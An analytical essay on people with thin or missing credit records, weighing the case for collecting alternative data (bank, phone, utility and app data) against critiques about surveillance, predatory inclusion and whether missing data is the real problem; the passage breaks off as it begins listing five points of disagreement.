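# When Helping Excluded People Requires Collecting More Data About Them

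## What a thin record is and why more data is offered as the remedy

Lenders, aid agencies and hospitals use software that judges people from their recorded history. A person has a thin record when that history is too short for the software to judge them reliably, or is missing altogether. The term comes from consumer lending. Credit bureaus collect borrowing and repayment data from lenders and sell it back to them, and a borrower with few entries in a bureau's records has a "thin file". The usual remedy is to record more. That can help include people who were left out, but it also creates records that a lender, an employer or a government can use to watch, pressure or exploit them.

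Selyukh (2023), in *Welcome to America! Now learn to be in debt*, a story for the US broadcaster NPR, describes the experience of My Nguyen, a 20-year-old neuroscience student from Vietnam at the University of Illinois Chicago. Bank of America turned down her application for a credit card in July 2022, and PNC Bank did the same in September. Nguyen had money and meant to pay the card off, but she had no US credit history, and she could build one only by borrowing. She eventually took a secured card, which is the common way around this problem. The customer gives the bank a deposit of, say, $200, spends against it, and builds a repayment history. Lacking a credit history can also cost renters money. Yazmin Lopez, who moved from Mexico as a teenager, lost application fees when landlords rejected her.

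For immigrants, a blank credit file is a poor indicator of risk. *Immigration and Credit in America* (Cookson, Guttman-Kenney and Mullins, 2025) uses the credit records of 6.1 million people born between 1975 and 1987, about 344,000 of whom had immigrated in their twenties. At age 30, the immigrants' credit scores averaged 27 points higher than those of non-immigrants of the same age in the same postal area. Yet by 37 they were 13 percentage points less likely ever to have had a car loan and 7 points less likely to have had a mortgage. Part of the car-loan gap may reflect preference, since surveys show immigrants are warier of borrowing for cars, though not of debt in general. But among immigrants born in the same year, those who arrived one year later still had fewer car loans and mortgages more than a decade on.

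### Empty, unscorable and damaged files

Nguyen was credit invisible, meaning no national bureau had a file on her. Other people are unscored because their file is too short or too old to produce a score. A FICO score requires little credit history. myFICO's *What are the minimum requirements for a FICO® Score?* lists one account at least six months old and one account that a lender has reported on within the past six months. Someone who repaid a car loan years ago and has paid cash ever since doesn't meet the second requirement, even if they made every payment on time.

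Other people have files with many entries, some of which show missed payments, debts in collection, or a bankruptcy. These files aren't thin, but they belong in the same discussion because credit scores rank these people about as inaccurately as they rank people with one or two accounts, and because their advocates propose the same remedy.

### How many people this describes

The most quoted count of Americans without a credit file was wrong by a factor of about two. It came from a 2015 report by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, which estimated that 25.9 million adults were credit invisible in 2010. Kambara (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, cut that figure to 13.5 million and added a new one for 2020, as shares of all US adults:

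| | 2010, as first published | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit invisible | 11.0% (25.9 million) | 5.8% (13.5 million) | 2.7% (7.0 million) |
| Unscored | 8.3% | 12.7% (29.7 million) | 9.8% (about 25 million) |
| Scored | 80.7% | 81.6% (191.3 million) | 87.5% (225.3 million) |

The error came from how the CFPB estimates the number of credit-invisible people. It subtracts the number of credit records from the census count of adults, so it counts anyone whose record is missing from its sample as invisible. The sample behind the 2015 report lacked every file that held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. The report also had a smaller error in the opposite direction, because it counted files that held only a lender's inquiry as credit histories. Correcting this second error alone would have raised the invisible share to 12.0%.

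Most of the people the correction reclassified moved from the invisible category to the unscored category, so they still had no score. The correction therefore lowered the estimated share of adults without a score in 2010 only slightly, from 19.3% to 18.5%. The share itself then fell to 12.5% over the following decade.

Other papers had already used the old figure by then. Gibbs, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Credit Reporting Data*, relied on the 2015 report in stating that roughly nine in ten US adults have a credit history on file; the corrected share for 2020 is 97%. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, cited the 11% as the share of consumers who are unscored, which was wrong even before the correction.

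People disagree about how to respond to the smaller number. In American Banker's *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was*, Kelvin Chen of the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, suggests that credit invisibility is rare enough that it may one day need case-by-case treatment rather than a large campaign. Jennifer Tescher of the Financial Health Network, a non-profit, points instead to the unscored group, who have a credit file but no score. Tescher has the stronger case, at least on the numbers, because seven million people might suit case-by-case treatment, but another 25 million are harder to handle that way.

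No comparable count of credit files exists for the whole world, and the nearest measure is account ownership. The World Bank's *Mobile Phone Technology Powers Saving Surge in Developing Economies* (2025) reports that 1.3 billion adults have no financial account. More adults than that lack a borrowing history, since a savings account does not create one. About 900 million of the 1.3 billion own a mobile phone, including 530 million who own a smartphone, which is why so many proposals for assessing them as borrowers start with phone data.

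### How a score works

A credit score predicts how likely someone is to default, based on other people's past behaviour. Tens of thousands of US firms send the credit bureaus monthly reports on who owes what and who has paid. Gibbs and colleagues explain that a company builds a score by taking files as they stood on some past date and checking which borrowers defaulted over the next 24 months, usually by falling 90 days behind on a payment. It then fits a statistical model to predict default from the contents of the files. The inputs are payment history, amounts owed, the length of the history, the mix of loan types and recent applications for credit. Income is not included, largely because the bureaus have never collected verified figures for it.

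For a new applicant the model gives a probability of default, *p*, and the company converts it to a more convenient scale, typically 300 to 850:

score = *a* − *b* · ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

The constants *a* and *b* only set the range. Because the scale follows the logarithm of the odds, the same drop in score raises risk by different amounts at different points on the scale. In an invented example, a score of 600 means a 20% chance of default, and the odds of default double with every 50 points lost. Falling from 800 to 700 then raises the risk from about 1.5% to about 6%, while falling from 600 to 500 raises it from 20% to 50%.

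The lender next picks a cut-off and refuses applicants whose predicted risk is above it. The cut-off depends on how much a good loan earns and how much a bad one loses. Many lenders also charge more as the predicted risk rises.

Researchers use the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well a score ranks people. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Albanesi and Vamossy found an average of about 0.86 for a widely used US score. Comparisons between studies are rough because the AUC depends on who is in the sample.

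### Why few entries make for poor predictions

Consider everyone whose file holds a single credit card, eight months old, with no missed payment. Some will default and most will not, but their files are nearly identical, so the model has to give them nearly identical scores. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, put this formally. A lender observes a signal *s*, equal to the applicant's true risk plus random noise. With the score as the only signal, the lender's best estimate of the risk is a weighted average:

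*x* = ( *h*·*s* + *h*₀·*μ* ) / ( *h* + *h*₀ )

In this formula *μ* is the average risk in the applicant's group, *h* is the precision of the signal (one divided by the variance of the noise), and *h*₀ measures how tightly true risks cluster around the average. The shorter the file, the smaller *h* is, and the further the estimate moves from the applicant's own signal towards the group average.

Suppose a lender scores risk on an arbitrary scale where higher means riskier, and refuses anyone above 4. An applicant's own signal is 2, and the group average is 6. If *h* is three times *h*₀, the estimate is 3 and the lender approves. If *h* is a third of *h*₀, the estimate is 5 and the lender refuses the same person. Neither decision involves prejudice, and the lender's estimates are right on average.

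Blattner and Nelson found that credit records for 50 million US consumers fit the theory. Because nobody can observe how a rejected applicant would have repaid, they checked whether rejected mortgage applicants kept up with their other loans. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with ten to fourteen. It was 0.82 for people with no past default and 0.72 for people who had once fallen 90 days behind. Low-income and minority applicants were more likely to have the less informative kinds of file, which accounted for about half of the accuracy gap between them and everyone else.

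Researchers disagree about whether this calls for new data. Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group, and in another test gave the smaller groups more weight in training. Neither step narrowed the gap much, so they attribute it to the contents of the files. Albanesi and Vamossy used only ordinary credit files to build a machine-learning model that raised the AUC from 0.74 to 0.86 for the poorest fifth of consumers and from 0.87 to 0.91 for everyone else. The model also ranked people with thin files almost as well as people with thick ones. If that result holds up, lenders could fix a good part of the problem without collecting new data.

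The two results are less contradictory than they look, because one covers mortgage applicants and the other covers everyone with a file. Both studies also count any history shorter than ten years as thin, which includes many people with usable scores. Neither result helps Nguyen, because no model can extract information from an empty file.

### What extra data can add

New data gives lenders their first evidence about the credit invisible. *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* (Chioda, Gertler and colleagues, 2024) studied applicants to a Mexican card issuer tied to the delivery app Rappi for whom the credit bureau could not produce an ordinary score. A model that used their app orders, phone type and a few other sources reached an AUC of 0.752. The AUC was 0.707 for applicants with at most two orders and 0.777 for those with 27 or more, so a thin record reduces accuracy in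 the alternative data too. The repayment data came only from applicants the issuer had accepted, so the model's accuracy for those it turned away is unknown.

An unscored person has some credit history, but it is usually too old or too sparse to score. About 15 million of the 25 million unscored Americans in 2020 had stale files. Bank data showing several months of rent and wages could plausibly bring such a file up to date, and lenders already use bank data this way. FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* compared models built on bureau files, bank-account data and both together, and the combined model predicted best overall and in every subgroup.

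For people with past credit trouble, better information helps some and hurts others, because it separates cases that a score lumps together. Albanesi and Vamossy found that 22% of borrowers labelled subprime defaulted at the rate of the safer category above them, while 15% defaulted at the rate of the riskier one below. A more accurate lender would approve more of the 22% and refuse more of the 15%. Gibbs and colleagues note that a score treats someone who defaulted after a mass layoff exactly like someone who defaulted through carelessness, and extra data might help lenders tell them apart. Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, in *Invisible Primes*, found that the people who gained most from one online lender's use of alternative data (information from outside the traditional credit file) had low scores and short credit histories but were unlikely to default.

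The evidence is strongest for lending, but the pattern recurs wherever a system depends on past records. A government that pays aid to the households on its register misses poor households that were never added. Biometric Update's *Major financial inclusion progress made since 2011, World Bank says* reports that some 850 million people have no identity document. A medical model built on data from few patients in a group tends to make more mistakes about that group. Speech software works worst in the languages with the fewest recordings.

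In all of these cases somebody can offer to fill the gap by recording more, but this exposes more of people's lives. Rappi sells groceries, alcohol and medicines, so the order history that helps an applicant get a card also describes fairly well how that person lives. A refused application causes immediate, visible harm, whereas nobody can foresee, when the person applies, every later use of the data. When is the gain in access worth the added exposure, and who should decide?

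## The case for fuller records

People who want lenders to collect more data give more weight to the gain in access. They argue that lenders turn away many good borrowers only because they cannot tell them from bad ones, and that lenders treat a blank file as a warning. In their view, a person no lender can assess is already worse off, before anyone misuses any data. *Cracking the Credit Code* (2026), from the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's arm for investing in private companies, is the fullest recent version of this case. Most of the measurements come from economists who study digital credit and from FinRegLab, a US research non-profit that tested bank-account data.

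The harm goes beyond one refused loan. Blattner and Nelson point out that insurers and employers also screen people by credit score. The trap Nguyen faced, in which only borrowing builds a record, can also keep whole groups behind over time. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis", after a term economists use for entrenched unemployment. If lenders collect no more data, an earlier lack of data will keep holding people back.

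IFC adds that many of these people already have plenty of data. A stallholder who takes mobile payments all day leaves a detailed record with a phone company, but no bank can use it. IFC describes women and informal workers in this position as "data-rich" but invisible. On this view, much of the exposure has already happened, and the stallholder has not yet benefited from it. IFC estimates that three billion people lack enough credit history to borrow.

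### The break-even arithmetic

A small calculation shows where a lender's cut-off comes from. Suppose a lender earns a margin *r* on every loan that the borrower repays, after its own costs, and loses a share *l* of every loan that goes bad. If the risk of default is *p*, its expected profit per dollar lent is

(1 − *p*) · *r* − *p* · *l*

The lender's expected profit on a loan falls to zero when the probability of default, *p*, equals *r* / (*r* + *l*), so that is the cut-off. With a margin (*r*) of 15% and a loss (*l*) of 60%, one default cancels the earnings on four repaid loans, and the cut-off is 0.15 / 0.75, or 20%.

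Now suppose 1,000 applicants with thin records each want a $100 loan, and their average risk of default is 25%. The lender would lose $3.75 per loan, so it refuses everyone, including the 750 who would have repaid. Then it gets new data, such as six months of bank transactions, that splits the group into 500 people with a 10% risk and 500 with a 40% risk. It approves the safer half and earns $7.50 per loan. It still refuses the riskier half, who are no worse off except that they have handed over their data.

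The same kind of signal can also exclude people. Suppose another 1,000 applicants have an average default risk of 15%, and the lender approves them all because it makes $3.75 per loan. A signal then splits them into 500 people at 5% risk and 500 at 25%. The lender expects to lose money on the riskier half and refuses them, although 375 of those 500 would have repaid.

| | Average risk 25% | Average risk 15% |
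|---|---|---|
| Approved without the signal | 0 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Risk of each half, with the signal | 10% and 40% | 5% and 25% |
| Approved with the signal | 500 | 500 |
| Lender's expected profit, before and after | $0, then $3,750 | $3,750, then $5,625 |

The lender gains in both cases, which helps explain why lenders like more data whether or not it helps applicants. The effect on applicants depends on which side of the cut-off their group starts on. The signal also has to be strong enough to change the lender's decisions. If it splits the 25% group into 22% and 28%, the lender still refuses everyone in the group and now also holds their bank records.

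The case for fuller records is therefore strongest where lenders already refuse nearly everybody. IFC reports that only 6% of microenterprises and 1.9% of small enterprises in Ethiopia have formal loans or credit lines. Kifiya, an Ethiopian company that builds lending software for banks, scores such businesses on mobile payments, utility bills and, for farmers, weather and soil data. Borrowers start with small loans that need no collateral, and the limit rises as they repay, so the lender builds the missing credit record as it lends. Banks using the system have lent $340 million to 713,000 small businesses.

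The same arithmetic applies to lenders that charge riskier groups more instead of refusing them. To break even on the whole 25% group, the lender in the example needs a margin of *l* · *p* / (1 − *p*), which is 20%. With the signal, it could lend to the safer half at a margin of 6.7%, but to the riskier half only at 40%. Without the signal, a safer applicant still gets the loan but pays three times the margin their own risk justifies.

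IFC cites a 2012 study in which Turner and colleagues added alternative data to US credit files. Among people with thin files, 64% moved to a better credit standing and 1% to a worse one. Among people who already had a score, 25% moved to a safer tier and 6% to a riskier one. These figures favour the supporters, though a better standing does not guarantee a loan. IFC also asks whether the lenders judged the downgraded people fairly, and whether those people could still borrow elsewhere.

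### What better scores would be worth

Blattner and Nelson give the most careful estimate of the harm from missing information. The credit score they studied was 7% less accurate, measured by AUC, for minority mortgage applicants than for other applicants, and 9% less accurate for low-income applicants than for richer ones. They then modeled a mortgage lender and, in the model, made the score equally precise across groups without changing any applicant's true risk.

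In the model, the approval rate for minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points from about 35%, closing roughly half the gap with everyone else. Nearly half of that rise came from approving people whom lenders had been refusing by mistake. For low-income applicants the gain was only 0.8 points, partly because the better score also identified people whom lenders had been approving by mistake, so new refusals nearly offset new approvals.

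The estimate does not show which additional data would narrow the accuracy gap between groups. When Blattner and Nelson added records of payday loans (small, expensive loans that borrowers repay from their next wage) to their models, the gap did not shrink. The half of the gap that the type of file does not explain was concentrated among people with no past defaults. They suggest that some of these people have less stable incomes, and even a long record of past payments may not predict a future job loss. They conclude that disadvantaged groups may need more chances to generate credit data, which in practice could mean more chances to borrow rather than more monitoring.

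Better predictions can also benefit some groups more than others. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional default models with machine-learning models on US mortgages and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from the newer methods. Approvals would probably rise in every group, but average prices could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers. The paper compared the methods on the same data, but new data could have the same effect.

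### What happened when Chile deleted records

A Chilean law provided a large test of the claim that lenders treat missing information as a sign of risk. In February 2012, it ordered credit bureaus to stop reporting existing defaults for anyone whose unpaid debts came to less than 2.5 million pesos, about $5,000. The law covered 2.8 million people, or 21% of adults, and its supporters wanted to help families whom the 2010 earthquake had pushed into debt. Once it took effect, lenders could no longer take a clean file as evidence that a borrower had never defaulted.

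Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, studied the effect of deleting default records, using data on every bank borrower in the country. They trained one model to predict default with the deleted records and another without them, then compared each borrower's two predictions. Without the records, predicted risk rose for 61% of borrowers. These were mostly people with no defaults, whom the model could no longer distinguish from people who had defaulted.

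They then compared the borrowing of people whose predicted risk had changed with that of people whose predicted risk had stayed the same. People who now looked safer borrowed 11.8% more, and people who now looked riskier borrowed 6.4% less. Because the second group was larger, total borrowing fell by 3.5%, or about $40 million over six months. The median interest rate on small loans rose by 5.3 points from 26%. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Wiping People’s Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* (2019) reports larger declines for lower socioeconomic groups (9%) than for wealthier people (6%).

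A milder version of this happened in the United States in 2017, when the credit bureaus removed public records other than bankruptcies from credit reports. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* reports that people whose records were removed were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card a year later. Among people who had never had such a record, credit shifted from parts of the market where the records were common to parts where they were rare.

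This is strong evidence that hiding information does harm, and that much of the harm falls on people who resemble the intended beneficiaries. It is weaker evidence for collecting new kinds of data. Chile removed information about whether a person had defaulted, which lenders already knew to be useful, and nobody can assume that data on phone use or shopping habits would be as useful. Liberman and colleagues say they did not count benefits outside the credit market, such as better job prospects for people with a cleared record. One of the four researchers, Luis Opazo, worked at the Chilean Banking Association.

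In another simulation, lenders lost access to borrowers' gender, and predicted default rose disproportionately for women. Leaving gender out of a model is a common way to prevent discrimination, but here it would have made women look riskier than they were.

### What IFC found about women

IFC uses women as its main example of people whom fuller records could help. Its researchers interviewed more than 30 people in the industry and built a database of 448 firms that use alternative data for credit scoring. They also analysed data from two lenders. Eshandi, which lends in Zambia, supplied more than a million loan applications from 2024, and Vexi, a Mexican credit card company, supplied surveys of more than 7,000 customers.

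IFC concludes that women often do better than men once they get credit. Eshandi's software scores applicants from 0 to 1 on their mobile-money history and automatically approves those above 0.9, for loans that average about $20. Women scored higher than men of the same age and location, and 25% of female borrowers received four or more loans, compared with 22% of male borrowers. At Vexi, women and men both started with a credit limit of about $65, but among customers of four years or more, the average was about $350 for women and $320 for men. Yellow Factoring, a lender in Cameroon, told IFC that it charges women 1.8% a month and men 2.2%.

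The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The gap in Eshandi's scores is about 0.0006 on the 0-to-1 scale. It is statistically significant because the sample is huge, but it could change the lending decision for hardly anyone. IFC puts women at 58% of Eshandi's active borrowers in one place and around 40% of its borrowers in another. The two figures may count different people, since Eshandi also works outside Zambia, but IFC does not explain the difference. The repeat loans could show reliable repayment, as IFC believes, or a continuing need to borrow $20.

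The Vexi comparison has a different weakness. It compares new customers with long-standing ones instead of following the same people over time, so the long-standing customers' higher limits may partly reflect which customers stayed. In the surveys, women made up about a quarter of new customers and 15% to 20% of those who had been customers longer.

IFC did not evaluate how well any of the 448 firms' models perform. Most of the models don't take gender into account, and IFC calls the gains for women "largely incidental". Only 12% of the firms mention women in their public material. About 78% mention people with thin files or low incomes, but IFC says it cannot tell whether they target these people or are protecting their reputation. About 65% of Vexi's customers are first-time borrowers, compared with 12% at Kaleidofin, an Indian firm whose customers are nearly all women.

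IFC also warns that a model can underrate a woman who shares a phone with her family, because the phone's records mix her behaviour with theirs. It wants closer supervision rather than less data, with lenders auditing their models for bias and reporting results separately for men and women, and regulators testing new models in supervised trials. It also wants phone companies, utilities and online platforms to share customers' data with lenders when the customers consent.

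IFC has a financial interest in this field. Through Banking on Women and similar programmes, it has invested or raised more than $12.5 billion for 346 financial institutions, and the World Bank Group has promised to get capital to 80 million more women and women-led businesses by 2030. IFC found some of the 448 firms through its own project lists and based its company profiles largely on what the companies told it. The findings may still be right, but the cautions are the most credible part of the report because IFC had little to gain by including them.

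## Three cases against: exposure, needless data and the wrong remedy

IFC treats missing records as the problem and asks how lenders can fill the gaps safely. Critics reject that starting point but disagree with one another about why. Some argue that a fuller record itself harms people whom governments, employers and the police already watch. Others accept some extra data but think lenders collect far more than they need. A third group thinks that low incomes and expensive products shut out more people than missing data does, so better prediction mostly sorts poor people into finer grades.

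### Exposure as a cost

Officials have monitored poor Americans for centuries. *Privacy, Poverty, and Big Data* (Madden, Gilman and colleagues, 2017) begins with colonial towns, most of which had an "overseer of the poor" who tracked poor people and either chased them away or auctioned off their labour. Twentieth-century welfare officials raided recipients' homes at midnight. More recently, states have subjected single mothers on public assistance to drug tests, fingerprinting and questions about their relationships. Justice Douglas pointed out in a Supreme Court dissent that nobody spent as much policing subsidies to farmers and airlines.

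Madden and colleagues argue that new records add to this monitoring and harm poor people more than they would others. A poor victim of identity theft has less money to put things right, and may face a wrongful arrest or lose wages to someone else's child support order. Welfare agencies check applicants against other government and commercial databases, many of them out of date, and have wrongly refused benefits to thousands of people. Benefits and police systems also exchange records. Data about contacts adds a further risk, because poor people's friends and neighbours are often poor too, and a model that scores people by their contacts will give them lower scores for it.

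Few people can avoid this by staying offline, because schools, employers and benefit offices increasingly require online platforms. The article draws here on Virginia Eubanks, who wrote about agencies tracking what welfare recipients buy, and Seeta Peña Gangadharan, who wrote about people who first come online when tracking is already widespread.

The sociologist Tamara Nopper applies the argument to credit scores in *Credit Scoring and the Risk of Inclusion*, a statement for a US House committee published by the research institute Data & Society. Nopper asks whether inclusion may really be "compulsory visibility", meaning exposure that people have to accept to take part. Nopper also warns of a "visibility penalty", where a system that already treats a group worse can punish its members more once it sees them more clearly. A household short of money has to choose which bill to pay late, and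 at present the company owed the money may be the only one that knows. Once the late payment enters a credit file, lenders and landlords can see it too.

Nopper doubts that excluded people are the main beneficiaries. The three national credit bureaus founded VantageScore in 2006 to compete with FICO, and VantageScore later backed a bill that encouraged the big US mortgage buyers to consider other scores. Its chief executive promised more "inclusiveness". Nopper sees a contest between companies, in a market where borrowers are not the bureaus' customers and cannot opt out. Nopper may be right about the motive, but a self-interested competitor can still help people. VantageScore will score someone whose only account is a month old, while FICO requires an account that is at least six months old.

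Angel Lin of the Greenlining Institute, a US racial-justice group, has a narrower objection. Lin accepts that some alternative data can widen access to credit if lenders choose it carefully, but opposes the use of social media activity, biometric data and search history. Data brokers collect much of this data under far lighter rules than credit bureaus face, so people often cannot find out what a broker holds on them or correct it.

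The hardest objection to the exposure argument comes from one of its own proponents, Michele Gilman, who helped write the 2017 article. *The Surveillance Gap*, which she wrote with Rebecca Green (Gilman and Green, 2018), describes people about whom governments and charities know too little, and who miss out on services and legal protection as a result. It links this gap to ill health, unstable incomes and neglect by policymakers, and concludes that "having too much privacy can be as injurious as having too little". A defender of the exposure argument therefore can't just recommend leaving people unrecorded, and would do better to focus on who holds the record and what the person in it can do about its use.

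### Letting people in on bad terms

Giving an excluded group access can also leave its members worse off if the terms are bad, a practice called predatory inclusion. Seamster and Charron-Chénier set out the idea in 2017, in *Predatory Inclusion and Education Debt*, to explain why student debt had grown so much faster among Black Americans than among white Americans over the previous decade. Differences in educational attainment did not account for the gap, which Seamster and Charron-Chénier blame on lenders who offer Black households services they need, but on terms that limit or eliminate the long-term benefit.

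Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor's *Race for Profit* (2019) found the same pattern in US housing policy. After decades in which Black Americans could rarely get ordinary mortgages, a 1968 housing act opened home ownership to many of them. AAIHS's *Redlining, Predatory Inclusion, and Housing Segregation* explains that the government did this by insuring loans from unregulated mortgage banks. According to Shelterforce's *The Age of Predatory Inclusion* (2020), corrupt appraisers approved houses with leaking roofs and missing boilers, and the buyers had no money for repairs. When a buyer lost the house, the government still paid the lender.

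The break-even cut-off, *r* / (*r* + *l*), shows why lenders went along with this. A full government guarantee cuts *l*, the loss on a bad loan, to nearly zero. This raises the cut-off to nearly 100%, so the lender can profit from lending to buyers who will probably lose their homes. A high price also raises the cut-off. With a margin of 60% and a loss of 60%, a lender breaks even when half its borrowers default.

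The housing programme needed no new kind of data, so it is not direct evidence against alternative data, but it does show that approvals are a poor measure of benefit. The 713,000 Ethiopian businesses that borrowed through Kifiya's system may well be better off, but the number of loans doesn't show that. The definition is also open to dispute. A loan at twice the usual price can be better than no loan and still leave the borrower with much less than a fair loan would have. Seamster and Charron-Chénier's wording covers that case, but a strict test of "worse off than before" does not.

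### Data that adds little

*Knowing the Score* (2014), by Robinson + Yu, the consultancy that later became Upturn, made an early case that lenders collect needless data. It divides alternative data into two kinds. *Mainstream* alternative data concerns payments, comes from a business that deals with the person directly, and arrives at regular intervals. Rent, phone and utility bills are the usual examples. *Fringe* alternative data is everything else, such as criminal convictions, the number of friends someone has on a social network, or how quickly they scroll through a lender's website. Robinson + Yu recommended that consumer advocates seriously consider putting mainstream data into credit files, and treat fringe data with suspicion until someone had publicly shown that it was predictive and fair.

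Part of the suspicion is that lenders collect fringe data because it costs them almost nothing. *When All Data Is Credit Data*, by the legal scholar Nikita Aggarwal (2023), takes its title from a 2012 remark by Doug Merrill, who ran the US scoring company ZestFinance. Merrill said that hundreds of sources were "trivially available on the net" and granted that much of the data was missing or wrong. He argued that a model could still use it to identify people who were much safer than typical payday borrowers, so that lenders could offer them a loan far cheaper than one at 700% a year.

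The best-known evidence on plain payment data is Brookings' *Give Credit Where*, a 2006 study with PERC, an economic policy think tank. The researchers added energy and phone payments to credit files, built models on the combined data and compared the predictions with what people did over the following year. People with thin files had a spread of risk similar to that of the general population. The added data cut the rate of serious default among previously unscorable people by more than 20%.

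PERC followed this in 2012 with a study of more than four million files, in which more than 80% of the unscorable thin files became scorable. IFC's figure that 64% of people with thin files moved to a better credit standing also comes from this study, so one of the best numbers in the case for fuller records is based on data about ordinary bills. Robinson + Yu point out that outsiders cannot reproduce PERC's results because the underlying data is proprietary.

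A small calculation shows why a few plain facts might give a lender most of the information it needs. In the earlier example of Blattner and Nelson's formula, one fairly precise signal (*h* = 3*h*₀) lowered an applicant's estimated risk from the group average of 6 to 3, below the lender's limit of 4. Suppose that signal is a year of bill payments. A second independent source of the same quality lowers the estimate to 2.6, and a third lowers it to 2.4. Neither changes the decision, though each reveals another part of the applicant's life. The extra sources could still matter to someone close to the cut-off, and to a lender with a million loans, for whom small gains in accuracy add up.

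In practice, data sources are rarely independent, so those added later are worth even less. In a 2021 essay for the IMF, Aggarwal notes that borrowers who use Apple phones or spend longer reading the terms tend to repay more reliably, but that many such signals are only proxies for things like income.

The sceptical half of this position is out of date, because researchers have since published tests of fringe data. In the Mexican study, app orders and phone type ranked people with no usable bureau score reasonably well. Robinson + Yu also concede that mainstream data cannot reach people with very thin files or none. Someone who rents a room and pays the main tenant in cash, for example, has no bills to report. Even among people who do pay such bills, FinRegLab's *Utility, Telecommunications, and Rental Data in Underwriting Credit* estimates that only 2% to 5% have the payments in their credit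 files after 20 years of advocacy.

### The dispute over utility bills

Critics who worry about exposure disagree with Robinson + Yu even about data as plain as utility payments. *Full File Utility Credit Reporting* (2026), from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a US non-profit, opposes any requirement that utilities report every customer's payments each month. Most gas and electricity companies now report only seriously overdue accounts that they have written off or passed to debt collectors. Under full reporting, each late bill would count, and a single payment 30 days late can cut a FICO score by 60 to 110 points. On the scale in the earlier invented example, losing 100 points quadruples the estimated odds of default.

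Many households would be at risk. In US census data for 2023 and 2024, 23.7% of all households and 37.4% of those with incomes under $50,000 had missed a utility bill, or failed to pay one in full, in the past year. These figures overstate how many would probably get a negative mark, since some of those households will have caught up within 30 days. Utilities' own figures are closer to what a bureau would receive. Peoples Gas, which serves the Chicago area, reported in January 2026 that 17% of its customers were more than 30 days late, and 26% in mostly non-white postal areas. Late payment there correlated more closely with race than with income.

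Most states also stop utilities from disconnecting elderly or disabled people and families with young children in the months when bills are highest. Some of these customers delay paying part of a winter bill because the law protects them, and full reporting would damage their credit.

NCLC argues that a bad history is worse than none, especially with landlords, employers and insurers. PERC's results seem to contradict this, since only 1% of people with thin files moved to a worse standing. But PERC's figure may not measure the harm NCLC describes. If its method treats an unscored person as starting at the bottom, almost any score counts as an improvement, even one that a landlord would like less than a blank file. People who are behind on their bills could also lose heavily even if the average person gains.

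Both sides have proposed compromises. PERC suggested that utilities could report a payment as late only when it is more than 60 days overdue, leave out small unpaid balances on closed accounts, and not indicate which customers receive a subsidy or are on a payment plan. Chi Chi Wu of NCLC told Marketplace's *The use of alternative data like on-time rental payments could help borrowers* that companies should report only good payments, and only for customers who knowingly opt in. Wu's proposal protects people better at first, but it has the weakness that Chile's deletion law exposed. If many reliable payers opt in, lenders may start to treat a missing payment record as a bad sign, which would hurt the people who stayed out.

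### When missing data is not the problem

Full reporting could be accurate and still not help a family that cannot afford its heating, because it would only show more companies that the family is short of money. Robinson + Yu cite a 2007 Federal Reserve study of more than 300,000 credit records, which found that conventional scores did not overstate the average risk of minority borrowers and probably understated it slightly. On this evidence, the large gaps in scores between racial groups mostly reflect real differences in people's ability to repay, which Robinson + Yu trace to unequal schooling, bias at work and other disadvantages. Blattner and Nelson find that scores are noisier for minority applicants, which is compatible with this because a score can be right about a group on average and wrong about many of its members. More data can reduce the noise, but it does not improve people's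 ability to repay.

Aggarwal, who writes mainly about Britain, gives the most careful version of this argument, calling alternative scoring's promise to reduce poverty and inequality "credible but strictly bounded". It is credible because better predictions and cheaper processing let lenders reach people they used to refuse. If the loans are affordable, they improve borrowers' lives by letting them cover a bad month and repay in a better one.

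Credit itself is a limited remedy, because a small, short-term loan rarely raises a poor borrower's income or wealth. The borrower has to spend it on immediate needs and then pay interest. British governments have nonetheless relied on consumer credit since the 1970s, partly to replace support that the welfare state used to provide. Household debt rose from about 30% of GDP in 1970 to almost 100% in 2008.

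The other limit is that lenders can use better information to find borrowers who underestimate the cost of a loan, and to charge each one as much as they will accept. Matching prices more closely to each person's risk also ends hidden subsidies, as in the earlier example, where the break-even margin for the riskier half doubled from 20% to 40%. If the riskier borrowers are also poorer, this moves money from the poor to the better off.

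A lender's model predicts whether a borrower will repay, not whether the loan will be good for them, so someone who repays by skipping meals counts as a success. The British payday lender Wonga, which collapsed in 2018, used thousands of pieces of data per customer and, according to a 2011 magazine profile that Aggarwal quotes, made its money by choosing borrowers carefully and keeping defaults low. Its loans still provoked a campaign led by the Church of England, after which Britain brought back restrictions on high-interest credit.

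Aggarwal would therefore regulate loans more than data. The main proposals are stronger duties on lenders to check that borrowers can afford to repay, tighter caps on interest rates, and investment in benefits, savings and wages. Aggarwal argues that limits on data could block useful technology. Nopper, by contrast, asks whether society could do without credit scores altogether.

The argument fits some excluded people badly. Nguyen had money and wanted a credit card, and the immigrants in Cookson and colleagues' study had higher scores than their neighbours but fewer loans. A missing record was plausibly much of their problem. Higher benefits and wages also take years to arrive, and a lender deciding today can change neither. Aggarwal admits that nobody yet has good estimates of how alternative scoring affects rich and poor borrowers, particularly in Britain, so the harms are plausible but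 unmeasured.

### Where the four views part

Suppose a lender offers a $300 loan to a cleaner with no credit file if she shares her rent and phone-bill payments and lets an app read everything else on her phone. IFC's approach would favour the deal if she consents and someone audits the lender's model. Nopper would want to know who else will see the records and what happens to her if she refuses. On Robinson + Yu's reasoning, the lender should see the payment records but nothing else on her phone. Aggarwal would look first at the interest rate and whether her wages can cover it.

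Their answers differ because they disagree on five points:

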